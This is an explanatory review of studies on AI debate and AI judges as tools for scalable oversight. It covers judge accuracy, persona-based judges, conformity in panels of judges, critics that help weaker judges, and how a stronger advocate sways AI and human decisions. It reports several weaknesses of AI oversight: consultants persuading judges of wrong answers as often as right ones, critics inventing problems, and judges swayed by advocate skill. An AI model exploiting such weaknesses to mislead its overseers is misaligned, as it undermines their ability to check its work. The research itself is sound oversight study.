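Sternlicht and colleagues compared 23 AI models with the human raters of 631 debate speeches. They replaced one person in each pair of raters with a model and measured agreement again. Some models agreed with the remaining person about as well as another person did, and Qwen-2.5-72B agreed slightly better. Matching human agreement is a modest standard, since the human raters often disagreed with each other.

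The stronger models also ranked the speeches in a similar order to the average of 15 human ratings, but gave lower scores. The gap varied between speeches. Qwen-2.5-72B gave expert debaters' speeches about 4 points out of 5, as people did, but gave GPT-2's speeches only about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. Lowering every score equally would not change who wins a debate, but penalizing one style of argument could. The model may have been right to mark GPT-2's speeches down, but there is no independent standard of speech quality to check this against.

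### Early tests on nine tasks

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used AI judges as stand-ins for people on nine tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics and questions about images. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultant. It also served as a judge, as did three weaker models.

Judges did better with debate than with consultancy. When only the debaters could read the relevant text, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, also did better with debate than when answering unaided, which is a harder test. Judges did better still when they could read the text themselves.

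On text-only questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate made GPT-3.5 a more accurate judge, made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suggested that these models' training had mainly involved answering questions, so judging debates was unfamiliar. Judges also often preferred one answer position, more so in debates than under the other protocols.

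A separate analysis covered cases where the AI argued for the answer it would have chosen, which is closer to how people use AI systems. A consultant convinced the judge about as often when its choice was wrong as when it was right. With an opposing debater, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices, though somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

### Conflicting results since 2025

In their COVID-19 experiment, Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas that matched the human judges' age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. After a debate, these AI judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. Without personas, GPT-4o scored 69.8% and the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B scored 70.7%.

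Carro and colleagues found less benefit. The table shows their results for six AI judges without personas or assigned beliefs, with the human result for comparison.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
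| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Among the AI judges, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant.

Prior knowledge probably explains part of the contrast with people. The facts about Concorde, quantum computers and the other technologies were likely in the models' training data, so most of the AI judges had little left to learn. GPT-5.2 removed a larger share of its errors than people did (37% compared with 28%).

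Prior knowledge cannot explain why some judges got worse. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the debaters are moderately stronger than the judge. On this view, Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to the debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and the small open models may have been too weak to follow it. GPT-5.2 does not fit this explanation well, because it still benefited despite being newer and generally stronger than Claude Sonnet 4.

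The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold a true or false general belief, which lowered their accuracy before the debate to about 50%. Debate then raised accuracy by 10 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7 for GPT-4o, but made no clear difference for the other three commercial models. Judges assigned a false belief rarely reached the correct answer, even after the debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. These results may partly measure obedience, because the researchers told judges to answer from the assigned perspective but also to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

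Prior knowledge may also have contributed to the high scores in the COVID-19 experiment, but it does not explain why the same model was almost 9 points more accurate with personas. Personas did not make GPT-4o's verdicts after debates more like those of the people it was imitating. It agreed with them on 66.1% of verdicts with a persona and 67.9% without one. Telling the debaters about the judge's persona also made little difference to accuracy, which was 77.3% when they did not know the persona.

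### Panels of AI judges

Larger panels of AI judges were not reliably more accurate in Carro and colleagues' experiments. After the debate, a majority vote of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 was right 53.8% of the time and a vote of seven was right 56.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The design made a large gain unlikely. Each debate went to two panels, one with a narrow majority assigned the true belief and one with a narrow majority assigned the false belief. If every judge had kept its assigned belief, exactly half the votes would have been right, regardless of panel size. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about panels whose judges make more independent errors.

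Discussion helped only panels that mixed models and personas. With seven judges, it raised the accuracy of mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of identical models fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be due to chance. Mixed panels of three showed no clear advantage from discussion. The researchers varied models and personas together, so the results cannot show which mattered.

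The main problem in uniform panels was conformity. In panels of three, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. Requiring agreement raised the minority's rate to 53.8% and reduced the panels' accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In uniform panels, minority judges who were right switched to a wrong answer more often than those who were wrong switched to the right one. Mixed panels showed the opposite pattern.

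### When a critic helps a weak judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested when a critic improves an AI judge's verdicts. A model wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a second copy of that model decided whether to agree with the solution and explained why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, only the model that wrote the solution argued.

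The study measured judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong solutions. For each type,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For wrong solutions, precision is the share of the judge's rejections that are justified, and recall is the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong solutions. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.41, because its F1 for wrong solutions is zero.

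The critic improved macro-F1 by between 7 and 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. It helped only when it was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, judges in the three successful pairings had done their own checking at least 91% of the time. In the other two pairings, the rates were 31% and 53%, lower than without a critic.

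Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal give an example of each outcome in *When does debate help a weak judge?* In one task, a program had to build a tree, a branching structure of points, whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. A subtree is a point together with everything below it. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, but the program wrongly treated 3 as possible. The judge accepted it at first, but after the critic pointed out this kind of case, the judge worked through the numbers and rejected the program. In another task, the critic correctly reported that a program failed when its input was zero, but the judge dismissed the objection by citing a special rule for zero that the program did not contain.

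Later rebuttals rarely changed the verdict in the successful pairings, where judges who saw only the opening arguments gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. One critique may therefore be enough for checking an answer, although rebuttals could still matter in training. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing the critic and judge on a small set of problems with known answers before relying on them. Five pairings are too few to generalize from, and the critics were free to agree, unlike debaters who must defend an assigned answer.

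### The stronger advocate's advantage

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how much an advocate's skill affects an AI judge's decisions. They used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four AI models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty AI judges, some of them the same model with different settings, then decided between arguments by different advocates.

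The stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, the range was 63% to just over 90%. The advocates' sides were chosen at random, so each should have won about half its cases if only the merits mattered. But these cases have no agreed right answer, so a judge was not necessarily wrong to favor the stronger advocate, which may have made better legal points.

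A judge whose verdicts depend little on the advocates' skill may simply be unable to tell good arguments from bad. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning showed one of the smallest average effects of advocate skill, but reversing the order of the arguments changed 58% of its verdicts, compared with 11% to 38% for the other judges. Only eight of the 20 judges consistently favoured one position in the order, so randomising the order would leave much of this instability in place.

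Suttle and Lillis also asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side would be more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs (kappa 0.12). Both graduates and the AI judges rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest. The AI judges consistently ranked GPT-4o's last, but neither graduate did. AI judges may therefore respond to features that people consider unimportant, but the graduates agreed with each other too little to be a strong standard for comparison.

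Two copies of one model would have no such advantage over each other, but the false answer may sometimes be easier to argue persuasively.

### AI assistance for human judges

Even if a person makes the final decision, an AI that analyses the case still influences it. In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, Suttle warns that a model doing research and case analysis "is shaping the decisions that human decision-makers make". The article also reports plans to give Crown Court judges AI assistants.

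Evidence on AI assistance is mixed. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did better than either the assistant alone or unaided people. But participants in Recchia and colleagues' study became more confident in an AI's wrong answers even after researching them. Research cited in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the AI critics sometimes invented problems.

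People in Carro and colleagues' experiment judged debates only modestly better when they discussed them with two AI models, and the gain could be due to chance. The two models defended opposite answers, so the discussion was more like a second short debate than a panel of independent judges.

Another option is to collect separate verdicts from a person and an AI judge, and investigate when they differ. The accuracy and agreement figures from Rahman and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how this would work with persona-based judges:

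| Person and AI judge | Share of verdicts |
|---|---|
| Both right | 57% |
| Only the AI judge right | 21% |
| Only the person right | 13% |
| Both wrong | 9% |

When the two agreed, they were right about 87% of the time, compared with 78.5% for the AI judge alone. Developers could accept those verdicts and send the remaining third of cases to experts. But nobody would review the 9% of cases in which both were wrong. As with any mixed panel, training debaters against such a panel could make these cases more common.
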